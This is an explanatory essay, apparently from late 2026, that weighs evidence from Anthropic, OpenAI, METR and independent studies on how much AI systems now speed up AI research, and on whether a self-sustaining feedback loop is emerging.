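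Gains could also spread through revenue. If better models earn more, developers can buy more chips and collect more data to improve the next models. This requires broad capabilities from the start, since customers in most industries won't pay for a system that is good only at designing its successors.

The second and third routes both depend on how quickly other fields can supply feedback. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helps, while progress in biology may have to rely on real-world results that are slower and more expensive to get. Better models could reduce the number of experiments by predicting more of the results. But a company that did AI research fifty times faster than today would still have to wait five years to find out how many patients survive five years on a new drug.

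## What AI's part in AI research shows so far

AI research is a good test of the two views because some of its tasks, such as writing code, are much easier to score than others, such as choosing questions and judging results. The task-and-goal view predicts that AI will be far ahead only on the easily scored tasks, but if a single capacity is rising, AI should also improve at the others.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told prospective investors its own use of Claude speeds up development and strengthens its lead.

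### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

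Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and Claude adds 400 lines of useful tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Claude now writes 80% of the code and output has risen fivefold, but the engineer's original project takes as long as before. Anthropic does use Claude for this kind of extra work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

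Claude has also become more reliable. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and engineers may have changed which problems they gave Claude.

### Speeding up training

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

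The jump from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up looks smaller in minutes. If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's just over one. Opus 4 would save 40 minutes, and Mythos Preview would save about 19 more. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training.

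The comparison with a human researcher on the same code is still impressive, but if the task-and-goal view is right, this is the kind of task companies would automate first.

### Running experiments

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure includes time agents spend on failed attempts, with eight hours counted as a workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

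The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had grown too, so some of the rise may not be due to agents.

Agents' success rate rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction.

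In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the software engineer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, the company's best at the time, could solve only 8% of a set of research and engineering bottlenecks from the company's own work. Success in daily use could rise even without progress on such problems, because researchers tend to give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage.

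Anthropic has tested agents on a longer AI safety project, which studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves.

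The agents had 800 hours in total, compared with about 80 for two people working a normal week. They were also cheap, using about $18,000 of compute for the whole project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. The agents' success therefore shows how well they can search for a method when people have already defined the score.

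### Choosing questions

Anthropic's best evidence on research judgement comes from 129 moments in real coding sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Anthropic showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

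These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked them for the human's mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a share $x$ of all research decisions were wrong turns, a model with these success rates would beat the human at a rate of

$$0.64x + 0.20(1-x)$$

This reaches one half only when $x$ is about 0.68, so the researcher would have to get roughly two in three decisions wrong. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, because both models were tested on the same moments.

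Picking the next step is also a much smaller decision than picking the project. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using a classification from Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. That fraction could understate how much agents plan, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

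The same division of labour appears outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well.

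### Judging results

As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving people to find the rest.

The company's staff study from October suggests that human attention is scarce in general. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Claude agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. An agent that worked twice as fast would save only 10 minutes of a 100-minute session. People can run several sessions at once, so much of the waiting may not slow them down, but somebody still has to read what each agent produces. Setting up, directing and supervising the agents accounted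 for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, compared with 10% the previous autumn.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an independent experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. The experiment suggests that in mid-2026, engineering skill did not guarantee research that experts would accept. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, though, and newer models may do better.

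### How the figures fit together

Anthropic's broadest measure rates all these tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

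In the same month that it published these ratings, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with a model that writes over 80% of the code, speeds up a training program 52-fold and leads a quarter of the research, because those figures describe parts of the work rather than the overall speed of progress.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and that its work divides up in the same proportions as Anthropic's index. The speed-ups in this table are invented:

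| Kind of work | Days before | Speed-up | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads | 26 | 10 times | 2.6 |
| AI collaborates | 64 | 1.5 times | 42.7 |
| Little or no AI | 10 | None | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.8 times | 55.3 |

Even if the work that Claude leads took no time, the project would take almost 53 days, and progress would still be less than twice as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent on work that people and AI share. Raising the speedup on that shared work slightly, from 1.5 times to 1.75 times, would be enough to double the overall speed.

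### METR's estimate for October

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall speed of Anthropic's AI progress. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

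The central evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The figure is also uncertain because a point on such an index may not always represent the same amount of progress.

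METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's central estimate is therefore just compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI has not doubled its speed. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's range gives 1.24 and 2.6 times, so AI may have raised the speed by only 24% or more than doubled it.

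METR is less sure than Anthropic that the models of mid-July were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but accepts that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. They also raised the estimate from the 1.7 times that Anthropic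 had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey in May, including its small sample and how it framed the questions.

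### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can make a company move twice as fast without starting an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research was only about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, although it seemed to be strengthening.

METR's result doesn't show that the feedback has since become strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's compute has kept growing, even if its growth did not speed up, and its workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without more compute or staff. To find out whether one exists, researchers would need to estimate how much each new model raises research productivity when the company's compute and staff stay the same.

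Humans also still play a substantial role. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

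### One capacity or many automated tasks

AI's uneven performance across research tasks fits the task-and-goal view. AI is strongest at writing code and optimising programs, where computers can check the results. It does well at running experiments once people have set the goal, and it is weakest at deciding which goals to pursue and which results to trust. METR's doubling also concerns well-defined tasks, so it may overstate progress on less defined ones.

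The changes over time fit the single-capacity view somewhat better, because the harder-to-score tasks are improving too. Claude's success on open-ended coding problems rose steeply within six months, and its choices of next step improved between November and April. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also expects the skills of systems that can automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science, which would be much broader transfer than training experiments have found so far.

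Neither company has disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to know whether those gains came from targeted practice. Coding sessions produce records of what the researcher tried, what failed and what worked. A company could use these records to train a model on research decisions, and the model's better judgement would then be another case of task-by-task automation. Both explanations can be right if pretraining gives a model broad skills that make each further task easier to automate.

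The figures on separate research tasks are nearly all self-reported, and a Claude model judged both open-ended coding and next steps. METR reached its own conclusions but used Anthropic's data, while Kirgis and colleagues relied on the original authors to judge the agents' work. Repeating experiments like theirs on new unpublished papers with each generation of models would show whether scientific judgement is improving along with engineering.
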